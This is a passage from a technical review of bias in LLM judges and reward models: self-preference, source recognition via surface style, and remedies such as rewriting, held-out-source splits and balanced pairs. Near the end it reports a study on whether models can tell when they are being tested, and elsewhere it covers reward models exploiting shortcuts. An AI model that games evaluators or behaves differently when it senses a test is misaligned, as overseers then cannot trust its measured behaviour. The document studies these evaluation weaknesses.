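GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its programs failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, but it wrongly judged 128 of those failures as passes. These errors would raise its apparent pass rate by at most 2.3 points, which could still decide a close ranking.

Strong models' errors may be subtler and therefore harder for any judge to find. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still more likely to pass its own failures than the other model's: 5 times as likely when the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 times for GPT-OSS 120B, and 12 times for Qwen3 235B.

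This resembles the substitute-answer control, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. A model that checks its code before submitting it removes the bugs it can find, and it will probably miss the remaining bugs again as a judge. GPT-5 had no chance to remove the bugs in other models' programs, and some of those are easy for it to spot. This difference could produce a high ratio even if GPT-5 could not recognise its own code and had no preference for it.

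The role of recognition is similarly uncertain. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. But a judge may be more likely to identify a program as its own if it judges the program correct.

A vote among judges from five model families lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the other judges must also have been relatively lenient towards its failures. This could be because GPT-5's errors are hard for any judge to find, or because the other judges also favor its style.

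The pattern was less consistent with more subjective criteria. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, relative to how it scored models in general. By this measure, seven of the 12 judges overrated themselves and five underrated themselves. The reference scores came from a vote among five of the models, not from physicians.

### Choices without text, and labels without names

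A model might recognise its own output by the choices in it as well as by its style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with outputs that contained no text written by the models. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions and repeated the task 30 times. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

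The same models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. Two judges gave almost every selection the same scores. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after excluding those two judges and adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge.

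The selections carried some information about the source, but on average the judges did not favour their own outputs. Individual judges may still have done so, since Chae and colleagues found large differences between judges, and some that favour their own outputs could cancel out others that disfavour theirs.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's, regardless of who had made it. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as the judge's own. The effect was in the same direction for all ten judges and did not depend on who had actually made the selection. In a similar test on research proposals, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

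When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names in their medical rankings, the average bias instead fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Both results can hold, because a model may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself. Naming the author may therefore matter less than telling the judge directly that the work is its own, as happens when a model reviews its own draft within a conversation.

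### Reward models and the models they start from

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing chat model to produce scores. The reward model could therefore inherit a bias toward text like that chat model's, much as some reference-free translation metrics give higher scores to systems similar to themselves.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B by reinforcement learning, and found that the results depended partly on which model each reward model was built on. Reward models built on Tulu worked about equally well across a wide range of benchmark scores. Those built on a different chat model, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, often gave much worse results, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct both derive from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

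A reward model's preference for its base model's outputs could explain the poor training results. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct might reward Tulu for imitating Llama's style instead of giving better answers. But the results are only indirect evidence of such a preference, because a reward model can also fail by incorrectly scoring unusual answers from the model being trained.

The mismatch mattered much less when the reward models only had to choose the best of 16 answers by Tulu. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores predicted performance on this task well, with a correlation of 0.87. Reward models from other lineages could apparently judge Tulu's original answers, so the problem seems to begin when training changes what Tulu writes. A direct test would be to train reward models starting from two different chat models on the same preference data, then compare how each scores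 equally good answers by both chat models.

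## Randomising and standardising surface form

An evaluator can't use variable names or layout to recognise a system if those features no longer differ between systems. Before evaluation, developers can convert all outputs to one standard form, or give each output a form chosen at random from those that mean the same thing. Both methods remove only the source cues in the surface form.

The procedure has five steps:

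1. List the changes that should leave the score the same, such as renaming the nodes in a plan.
2. Apply those changes to the outputs of every source system, including the ones with no obvious style.
3. Do this to the training data and to every output that the evaluator will later score.
4. Check, for each source system separately, that the quality labels are still right.
5. Train a new classifier to name the source from the rewritten outputs. If it beats chance, some source cues remain.

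Rewriting only the test outputs is risky because the new form can itself affect the score. For example, random 24-letter variable names made most of the judges that Moon and colleagues tested more likely to accept programs.

### What to change in each kind of output

| Output | Changes | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| JSON or other graphs | Rename nodes, shuffle items whose order has no meaning, write numbers in one format | Run the same validity check on both versions |
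| Parse trees | Convert all trees to one labelling scheme | Convert the reference trees too, and inspect words whose verdict changes |
| Code | Reformat, rename local variables, remove comments | Run the same tests on both versions |
| Prose | Strip headings, bold text and lists, then paraphrase | Have people judge a sample again |

When a node in a JSON plan is renamed, the new name has to replace the old one in every link and in any description that mentions it, because leftover names can reveal the source system. Numbering the nodes in order of appearance preserves an order that may also be characteristic of the system. Shuffling them before numbering avoids this. JSON lists are ordered, so shuffling one is safe only if the task treats it as an unordered set.

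Two parsers can disagree because they follow different conventions, without either being wrong. Some labelling schemes treat "in" as the head of "in London", while others treat "London" as the head. Converting every parse tree to one scheme removes that difference. Randomising is less practical here, because few labelling schemes exist to choose from.

A tool that renames identifiers in code must keep any name that other programs or the tests refer to, and it won't remove cues in error messages or other quoted text.

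Prose is the hardest case, because no program can list all the ways to say the same thing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a solution for short answers. A language model first answers the question freely, and GPT-4.1 then writes both candidate answers in the style of that response. A further check tests whether the two texts are identical apart from the answer itself. This removes nearly every difference in wording, but a long argument has no answer that can be separated from the surrounding text in this way.

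### The JSON example with random names

In the invented example, A's plans were correct 80% of the time and B's 40%. An evaluator that used only the naming scheme reached an accuracy of 70% and an AUC of 0.71. Suppose the developer gives every node a random name and retrains the evaluator. The names now contain no information, so the best it can do is score every plan at 0.6, the overall share of correct plans. It accepts all 200 plans, 120 of which are correct, so its accuracy is 60%. Every correct plan ties with every incorrect one, so the AUC is 0.5.

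System C, which copied A's naming scheme, now also scores 0.6, down from 0.8. That is still far above the 30% of its plans that are correct, but C no longer gains from resembling A. An evaluator that checked whether the steps could be carried out in order would be just as accurate after the renaming.

Other cues may survive. Suppose A tends to write longer plans, so a classifier can still name the source of 75% of each system's plans from the number of nodes. It attributes 100 plans to A, of which 70 are correct, and 100 to B, of which 50 are correct. An evaluator that relies on these guesses can't get more than 60% of its verdicts right, the same as accepting everything. But its AUC is 0.60, because correct plans are more likely to be among those attributed to A. If the classifier names a share $q$ of each system's plans correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether a plan works,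 then

$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + 0.208\,(2q - 1)$$

Perfect recognition gives the original 0.71, and guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the renaming had removed the whole problem.

### One standard form or many random ones

With a standard form, the same output always gets the same score, and the evaluator has only one form to learn. However, the tool that converts outputs to this form may fail more often on one system's outputs. If it can't process 20 of B's 100 plans and 2 of A's, and leaves those 22 unchanged, the lack of conversion is strong evidence that a plan came from B.

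Discarding the failures can also distort the data. If B's 20 discarded plans were all incorrect, its share of correct plans would rise from 40% to 50%. When the tool fails because a plan is invalid JSON, and the task requires valid JSON, the developer should count that plan as incorrect. If the tool fails for any other reason, it needs fixing.

A shared format can reveal the source even when every conversion succeeds. *SGHA* (2026), which presents a system for finding research problems, converts its own proposals and those of rival systems into records with the same fields before a language model judges them. The judge doesn't see the system's name, but fields the system did not produce are marked "not provided". SGHA's proposals often include a formal problem statement and a list of assumptions, while the rival systems more often supply a motivation and an evaluation plan. The pattern of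 empty fields could therefore identify the system. Filling or deleting these fields would hide the pattern, but it could also hide a real weakness in a proposal, such as a missing evaluation plan.

Random forms avoid the need for one perfect converter, and they teach the evaluator that many versions of an output deserve the same score. In return, the evaluator needs more examples or more passes through the data, and its score for one output varies with the form it happens to get. Averaging over $k$ random versions $g_1(y), \dots, g_k(y)$ of an output $y$ reduces that variation:

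$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x, g_i(y))$$

If the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across versions, the average score of 16 independent versions has a standard deviation of 0.025. Scoring 16 versions takes 16 times as much computation as scoring one.

A developer can combine the two methods, for example by standardising number formats and spacing, where a program can do so reliably, and randomising names, where any fixed choice would be arbitrary. The random names and their lengths should follow the same distribution for every system.

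### What a classifier can still recognise

Sun and colleagues tested five chat models, training a new classifier after each change to the answers. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Text given to the classifier | Correct source named |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation, layout and other special characters removed | 95.1% |
| Layout alone, with the other text replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
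| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% |

Layout alone identifies the source 73% of the time, but removing both layout and punctuation lowers accuracy by only two points because the words also reveal the source. Removing one strong cue may therefore do very little to hide the source. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* reports that removing comments from C programs lowered recognition by only two to three points. Summarising hid the source much better, but a summary also drops details that an evaluator may need to judge the answer.

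The strength of the classifier also matters. On JavaScript programs with shortened names, the best classifier of Tihanyi and colleagues was still right 90.0% of the time, while logistic regression reached only 76.9% and a nearest-neighbour method 67.8%. A developer who had tried only the weakest method would have greatly underestimated the remaining cues. The classifier should be at least as capable as the evaluator, and its test tasks should not appear in its training data.

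Even after surface form is standardised, how a program works can help reveal which model wrote it. Tihanyi and colleagues measured how similarly data moves through pairs of programs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median similarity was 0.46 when GPT-4o wrote both programs, but 0.11 when GPT-4o wrote one and GPT-5 wrote the other. Renaming variables doesn't change how data moves through a program, and rewriting the logic could introduce or remove bugs.

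A classifier may also recognise a system by its typical mistakes. If B often omits a link between two steps, a missing link suggests that B wrote the plan and also makes the plan fail, so a good evaluator should respond to it. Running the source classifier only on correct outputs helps show whether it relies only on mistakes. If it can still identify the source, it is using something else.

### Reward models trained on paraphrases

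In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) report the clearest experiment on training with rewritten outputs. They altered RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways, including paraphrasing, adding typos and shortening variable names. They checked whether a reward model still preferred the better answer, not whether its scores stayed the same. Adding quotation marks to both answers might reasonably lower both scores but should not change which is higher.

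RewardBench's maths pairs contrast correct human solutions with incorrect ones by GPT-4. The correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, and the incorrect ones always put it under an "Answer" heading, so the format reveals the source. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. A model that used only the format would have fallen to zero, so the models also responded to other features. Giving both solutions the same format would have removed this cue with almost no effort.

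To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, the researchers had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each training answer $y$ into $\tilde y$. They then minimised

$$\left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the score in the training data and $\alpha$ is 10. The first term rewards agreement with the training score, and the second penalises any gap between the scores of the two versions. For comparison, they trained another model that treated each paraphrase as an extra example with the same score $s$. The table gives accuracy on the original pairs, followed by accuracy on the altered ones.

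| Part of RewardBench | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Penalty on score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3% | 93.0 / 80.8% | 90.5 / 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 54.1% | 67.5 / 54.6% | 66.4 / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3% | 79.8 / 72.6% | 78.9 / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9% | 85.2 / 67.0% | 84.9 / 69.1% |

With the penalty, accuracy on altered pairs rose by three to four points in three of the four parts, but accuracy on the original pairs fell by two to six points in all four. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the drop in accuracy caused by alterations roughly halved on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but a little over half of that reduction comes from a lower score on the original pairs. On Safety, accuracy fell on both sets, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a lack of safety examples in the training data.

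The benefit extended to alterations other than paraphrasing. On Reasoning, the average drop under all of these shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points, while the drop under paraphrasing rose from 4.9 to 5.5. Paraphrasing a technical answer may sometimes change its meaning, in which case a good reward model should change its verdict. Wu and colleagues checked the paraphrases only on a small scale.

The reward model with the penalty was also more useful for choosing among answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, either as the final output or as training data for a chat model, the one with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard one. Llama-3-70B judged these comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so its preferences may have contributed to the result.

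The experiment did not measure recognition of the source. The lower accuracy on the original pairs could mean that the penalty removed a shortcut, or that it made the reward model less sensitive to real differences. Measuring accuracy on counter-prior pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Why some reward models depend on exact words

How a reward model computes its score affects how well it handles rewritten answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit one uses DPO's score, which is higher the more training has raised the answer's probability.

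Suppose an explicit model takes one training step on a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. If only the output layer changes, the score of another answer $\bar y$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle$$

Here $h$ is the internal representation of an answer together with its prompt, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The update therefore also raises the score of a paraphrase of $y^+$ with a similar representation. In an implicit model, the change in score also depends on the exact words. Making "yes" more likely at the start of an answer leaves less probability for "certainly", so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred answer can fall.

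Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with four handwritten answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both learned to rank the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time. This is an extreme case because the models were trained on only eight answers.

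The results on ordinary chat data are less clear. After training on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, explicit models were right on 75.2% of new pairs, but on only 66.5% after GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. Implicit models fell from 64.6% to 60.2%. The explicit models stayed ahead but lost more accuracy. Part of both losses may come from the models' weaker French and Spanish, since they had only 1 to 8 billion parameters.

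The maths results fit well with the implicit models having learned a source cue. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models on RewardMATH, where the correct solutions are in GPT-4's style, and tested them on RewardBench's maths pairs, where the incorrect solutions are. A model that had learned to favour GPT-4's style would do badly after this reversal. The implicit models' score fell from 97.2% to 51.5%, while the explicit models' score rose from 97.1% to 98.8%. Other differences between the datasets, such as solution length, could also have caused the fall. But the explicit models could not have scored 98.8% if they had relied mainly on GPT-4's style, so evaluators do not always learn to rely on a source cue in their training data.

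### Ties and penalties in place of rewriting

Rewriting requires deciding which features belong to the surface. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that starts instead from the features that should matter, such as factual accuracy. A language model identifies these features and makes an answer better or worse on one of them, which gives pairs with a clear winner. Crome also takes two existing answers, attaches an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so a reward model that scores one higher because of its style is wrong.

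Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Even with the tied pairs, style could still affect the reward model's scores. The model could learn to score both answers low when they don't fit the question, but still score a familiar style higher when the answers fit.

Ye and colleagues instead build a list of suspected shortcuts, such as length and tone, into the training loss. Their method, PRISM, requires a larger reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers when the two are similar in these features, which pushes the model to learn more from pairs where the shortcuts can't help. It also penalises correlation between the reward and each feature. They found that PRISM improved accuracy on unfamiliar preference data. Like the penalty on length and win rate in the emotion study, PRISM may remove real signs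 of quality, and it can't address a source cue that isn't on the list.

### When style is part of quality

Which features count as surface form depends on what the evaluator should measure. Variable names don't matter when judging whether a program works, but they do when judging whether a colleague could maintain it. A developer who cares about both could score correctness on the rewritten program and readability on the original.

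For chat answers, people may disagree about how much layout matters. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language-model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. The share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time.

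Soumik concludes that the judges' preference is a bias, not a response to better readability. The gap is large enough to show that most of these judges overrate formatting. But 30 pairs are too few to show that people are indifferent to formatting, so stripping it all might remove a small real advantage.

Users sometimes ask for a particular style, and *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can match an answer's style to the request. One set of answers defines armed robbery in different styles. A terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one suits a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community workshop. Three reward models from the Skywork series averaged between 64.7% and 70.0%. Rewriting all the answers into one style would remove the difference the test measures.

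Paraphrasing also adds a style of its own. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared 13 markers of style in personal stories before and after three language models rewrote them. When the models were prompted only to rewrite, the markers shifted by an average of 1.16 standard deviations. When they were prompted to keep the author's voice, the markers still shifted by an average of 0.76, and 85% of them moved in the same direction as under a prompt for improvements. The size of the shift also depended on the model.

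This added style does little harm if one model paraphrases every output. It becomes a source cue if only some outputs are paraphrased, or if the paraphrasing model wrote some of them and so changes those less. Using the judge to paraphrase is also risky, since harmful self-preference rose when Mahbub and Feng had judges reword other models' answers. A paraphrasing model that is neither the judge nor one of the source systems avoids the last two problems.

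Even a good rewrite may not help if the evaluator's errors have little to do with style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 maths solutions by students that a language-model judge had mismarked by at least two points. Rewriting them in a standard format, with the same reasoning, left 64 of the marks (88.9%) still wrong by at least that much. Because the researchers had selected the judge's worst failures, some of the other eight might have improved if the judge had simply marked them again. Even after rewriting, the students' mistaken steps were much harder for a language model to predict than mistakes by other language models. This difference in the reasoning, which the judge is supposed to assess, could still reveal whether a person or a model wrote the solution.

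## Splitting, balancing and auditing data by source system

When rewriting outputs doesn't hide their source, developers can still change how they split, select and report their data. Most start with a random split, putting perhaps 80% of the labelled outputs in the training set and the rest in the test set. Every source system then appears in both sets, with the same surface features and about the same success rate. An evaluator that learns in training which systems tend to succeed can therefore raise its test score by recognising the source, just as it could by judging quality.

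A held-out-source split reserves all the outputs of some systems for testing. In the JSON example, a random split of A's and B's plans would have given an AUC of about 0.71, while testing on C's plans gave 0.5.

### Leaving out one system at a time

A single held-out system may be unusually easy or hard to judge, so developers can hold out each system in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out.

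They should then compute the AUC within each held-out system, because pooling the rounds can mislead. Suppose the data contains only plans from A and B, and the evaluator learns nothing except the average success rate in its training data. With A left out, it scores A's plans at 0.4, which is B's rate. With B left out, it scores B's plans at 0.8. When the rounds are pooled, every B plan ranks above every A plan and the AUC is 0.29, far below chance. Within each system the AUC is 0.5, the correct value for an evaluator that can't distinguish good plans from bad.

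The clearest measurement of how much random splits overstate a model's performance on new sources comes from medicine. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, combined 103,438 heart recordings from five sources, mostly hospitals or groups of hospitals. They trained models on four sources to recognise heart conditions and tested them on the fifth. Before each test, they estimated the result in two ways, by splitting the recordings from the four training sources at random and by leaving out one training source at a time. The table gives the average error of each estimate in AUC, with its standard deviation over the five choices of test source.

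| Model | Random split | One source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.11 (0.11) | −0.01 (0.14) |
| Transformer | +0.04 (0.03) | −0.03 (0.03) |
| Logistic regression | +0.05 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.04) |
| XGBoost | +0.07 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.03) |

The random split overestimated performance for all four models. Leaving out one source at a time gave estimates that were close to the true performance on average, though they could be far off for any one new source. These estimates can also be slightly too low, because each round trains on one fewer source than the final model. These models diagnose patients rather than evaluate other systems, but the statistical problem is the same.

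Some evaluators have passed tests of this kind. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trains a small verifier on maths solutions from four language models and has it choose among 64 solutions from a fifth. When the fifth model was Llama 3 8B, the verifier's choices averaged 40.5% accuracy on four sets of exam problems, higher than the model's own accuracy. All 64 solutions came from the same model, so recognising the source could not have produced the gain.

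An average can hide failures on particular systems. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learns small sets of executable checks from GPT-4.1's outputs and applies them to other models' outputs. F1 rose by as much as 54.4 points in some settings, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini showed no gain or a slight drop on one benchmark.

### Related models and shared prompts

Holding out one system is a weak test of an evaluator if a closely related system stays in the training data. Malik and colleagues drew the answers in one part of RewardBench 2 from eight models. Four are Llama 3.1 or Tulu 3 models, which share an origin, and two are versions of Qwen2.5. If only Tulu 3 70B were held out, the evaluator would still train on answers from Tulu 3 8B. Grouping the eight models by origin gives four sources. Leinonen and colleagues similarly merged databases that came from the same place.

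Training and test data should also use different prompts, because an evaluator can learn which prompts are hard. *IsoVRBench* uses separate prompts for its training, validation and test data. Several of its pairs can reuse the same original clip, so splitting by pair would have put some clips in both training and test data.

Suppose five systems each answer the same 100 prompts, and a developer reserves one system and 20 prompts for testing. The evaluator trains on the other four systems' 320 answers to the other 80 prompts. The strictest test uses the reserved system's 20 answers to the reserved prompts. The remaining 160 answers help explain a poor result. They include 80 answers from the training systems to reserved prompts and 80 from the reserved system to training prompts. If the evaluator does badly only on the second group, the change of system is the more likely cause.

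A held-out-source split also misses any cue that the held-out system shares with the training systems. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) trained classifiers to tell human writing from the output of six language models. Random forests trained without one of the six had an average AUC of 0.929 on the excluded model's text, and adding that text to the training data did not improve the result. Even a classifier trained only on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, did nearly as well on much newer models. If the correct answers in a dataset come from people and the incorrect ones from language models, holding out one language model will therefore not expose the cues that separate human from model text.

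### What a drop in accuracy means

A held-out-source split measures an evaluator's reliance on the source but does not reduce it. An evaluator trained on outputs from systems A and B will reward A's naming scheme whether or not developers test it on system C. Developers can use the split to choose the least dependent of several evaluators, but the chosen evaluator's score on that split will then be too optimistic. A fair final test needs outputs from another system that developers did not use to make the choice.

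A drop in performance on new systems can also have other causes. Features that predict quality in one system's outputs may not predict it in another's, as happened with some translation estimators trained on a single system. Holding out systems also leaves less training data.

In *A Small Step Toward Generalizability*, Scantlebury, Vost and colleagues (2023) show how to control for the data lost when filtering a training set. They trained a model to predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, after removing training examples that resembled the test examples. This reduced one dataset from 19,157 examples to 14,555. They then trained a second model on 14,555 examples chosen at random. Because the two training sets were the same size, any difference between the models must come from which examples were removed. They acknowledge that some similar examples remained, and that no threshold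 would remove them all without also removing too much data.

### DUD-E and the wrong kind of split

Drug screening provides an example of developers holding out the wrong thing. DUD-E is a public dataset for testing programs that predict which molecules bind to a given protein. It has 102 target proteins, 22,886 molecules that are active against them, and over a million decoys, which are molecules presumed inactive. These molecules are not outputs of competing systems, but the rule used to select them left a cue much as a source system would. For each active molecule, DUD-E's makers looked for decoys with similar physical properties, ranked the candidates by structural similarity to the active molecule, and discarded the most similar 75%. This made the decoys less likely to bind, but also made them recognisable as a group.

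Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained neural networks on three-dimensional models of each molecule in its protein. On new molecules for the same protein, these networks had an average AUC of 0.98, as did networks given a single dummy atom in place of the protein. Removing the protein at test time changed the AUC of the networks trained with it by only 0.0006 on average, so they hardly used it.

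Splitting by protein did not remove the cue. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 10 proteins and tested them on the other 92, and the average AUC was 0.80 whether or not the networks were given the protein. Without the protein-free network for comparison, 0.80 on unfamiliar proteins would have looked like evidence that the other network had learned how molecules bind. The protein corresponds to an evaluator's prompt and the decoy rule to the source, so the split gave the networks new prompts but kept the same source in training and testing.

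To remove the cue, Chen and colleagues replaced each protein's decoys with molecules active against the other proteins. The table gives the average AUC of networks that received only the molecule.

| Network trained on | Original decoys | Replacement decoys |
|---|---|---|
| The same protein | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| A protein with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| An unrelated protein | 0.618 | 0.500 |

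With the replacement decoys, networks trained on an unrelated protein did no better than chance. Those trained on the same protein still reached 0.927, because replacing the decoys had not removed a second cue, the resemblance between molecules that bind to the same protein.

A follow-up, *Robustly interrogating machine learning-based scoring functions* (Durant, Boyles and colleagues, 2025), found the same kind of problem in a different dataset, PDBbind, which records how strongly molecules bind. It compared five published models with baselines that were not given the three-dimensional structure. The table gives correlations with measured binding strength.

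| Information available | Standard test | Structures from 2019 or later | Same molecules with different proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule only | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Protein only | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Both, without their arrangement | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Full structure, best of five models | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Splitting by date made the task harder but barely changed the comparison. In the last test, each molecule appears with several proteins and binds to them with different strengths, so knowing the molecule helps very little. The protein-only baseline did best on this test, but with 365 examples its lead is within the margin of error.

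Durant and colleagues conclude that the published models learn only biases in the data. This somewhat overstates the evidence, since two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. But the results give no good reason to think the published models learned anything useful from the structures.

### Pairs from one system and equal wins between systems

To weaken the bias, developers have to change what the evaluator learns from. If both outputs in a pair come from the same system, the source can't predict the winner. Most of *IsoVRBench*'s interventions produce such pairs. However, training on them does not teach an evaluator to ignore the source. Suppose its score is a quality judgment $q$ plus a bonus $c_s$ for the source system $s$:

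$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c_s$$

Two outputs from the same system receive the same bonus, which cancels when the evaluator compares them, so training on such pairs does not reduce it. A reward model that starts with a preference for one system's style could keep it and apply it later when comparing outputs from different systems.

Yang and colleagues recommend keeping pairs of outputs from different systems, but balancing them so that each system wins half the time within each pairing. An evaluator that adds a bonus for one system then does no better on average, and training moves the two systems' bonuses closer together.

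Even when every system has the same overall win rate, an evaluator can still predict labels from which two systems are being compared. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, with equally many pairs of each kind. Every system wins half its comparisons, but the two names still predict every label. The same can happen across prompt types, for example if A wins all the maths pairs and B wins an equal number of chat pairs. Curci and colleagues similarly argue that a pool of generators weakens a stylistic cue only if the generators vary within each domain.

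Balancing can lose much of the information in a dataset. In the earlier pairwise example, A won 48 pairs and B won 8. Dropping A's wins until the two systems are equal leaves only 16 of the 56 pairs. Keeping all 56 and counting each of B's wins six times also balances the data, but it carries only about as much statistical information as 27 equally weighted pairs. Collecting more pairs that the weaker system wins is better where the budget allows.

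Balancing also makes mislabelled pairs more common, because many of the weaker system's apparent wins are annotators' mistakes. On the earlier rough estimate for EmoPrefer, their share would rise from 19% to about 25%. Having several annotators label the pairs marked as wins for the weaker system would help more than having them label a random sample.

When outputs receive individual scores, balancing means giving each system the same proportion of correct outputs. A developer could keep 120 of the 200 JSON plans: 20 correct and 20 incorrect by A, and 40 of each by B. The naming scheme would then have an AUC of 0.5. An evaluator trained on these 120 plans would predict that half of all plans work, so anyone who needs accurate probabilities would have to recalibrate its scores.

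### What to report with an evaluator's score

An evaluator that picks winners by source system can have higher overall accuracy than one that judges the plans. A won 48 of the 56 pairs discussed earlier, so an evaluator that always picks A is right in 86% of them. One that judges the plans and is right 80% of the time, whichever system wrote the better one, scores lower. Averaging the accuracy on A's wins and the accuracy on B's wins gives the first evaluator 50% and the second 80%.

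The following checks show how much a score could depend on the source system. Most need only the labels and a record of which system produced each output.

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Content-blind probes | Fit simple predictors to length, source and both, using the same split as the evaluator | A probe comes close to the evaluator's score |
| Within-source accuracy | Compute the AUC for each system, or compare outputs by the same system | The result is near chance although the pooled score is high |
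| Counter-prior pairs | Estimate win rates without the test labels, then count how often the evaluator picks the usual winner | It does so more often than label errors can explain |
| Held-out systems | Leave out each group of related systems in turn | Accuracy falls further than with an equally large random reduction in training data |
| Order | Present every pair both ways round | The verdict depends on position |

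Shuffling the source names across pairs and refitting the probe should bring its score to chance. If it doesn't, something other than the names is predicting the labels. Reporting results for each pairing of systems can also reveal problems that the average hides, although the samples may be small enough to need confidence intervals.

The order check matters because a strong preference for one position can outweigh everything else. Yang and colleagues found that a judge trained with the descriptions in only one order scored 79.7 when tested in one order and 30.9 in the other. They therefore trained and tested their main judges with both orders.

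Passing one check doesn't make the others unnecessary. Pairs of outputs from a single system can't show whether the evaluator favors that system, and a test on a new system can miss reliance on source cues if the new system shares them with the old ones. An evaluator that passes every check may still rely on surface features unrelated to the source, such as length.

### Crossed designs

Unlike these checks, a crossed design can separate a preference that all judges share from one that only a single judge has. In a crossed design, every judge scores outputs from every source system. Suppose two judges score two equally good systems, A and B. If both judges score A ten points higher, they share a preference for A. If one judge scores A ten points higher and the other scores B ten points higher, the systems' average scores are equal, and the preferences are visible only when the scores are broken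 down by both judge and system.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used such a design to study whether language models can tell when somebody is testing them. Six models supplied conversations with real users, and the same six judged all the conversations, with about 50 for each combination. A judge's score was its estimate of how likely the conversation was to be a test, so it did not measure quality. Li and colleagues divided the variation in scores as follows:

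$$\text{score}_{ijk} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + (\alpha\beta)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of generator $i$, $\beta_j$ is the effect of judge $j$, $(\alpha\beta)_{ij}$ is the effect of that particular combination, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the remaining difference between conversations.

| Part | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Generator | 11.25% |
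| Judge | 27.08% |
| Combination of generator and judge | 3.21% |
| Remaining differences between conversations | 58.47% |

All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the least likely to be tests. Self-preference doesn't explain this, because judges gave conversations from their own model family almost the same average score (0.498) as those from other families (0.521). All the conversations came from real use, so Li and colleagues argue that the generator should have had no effect.

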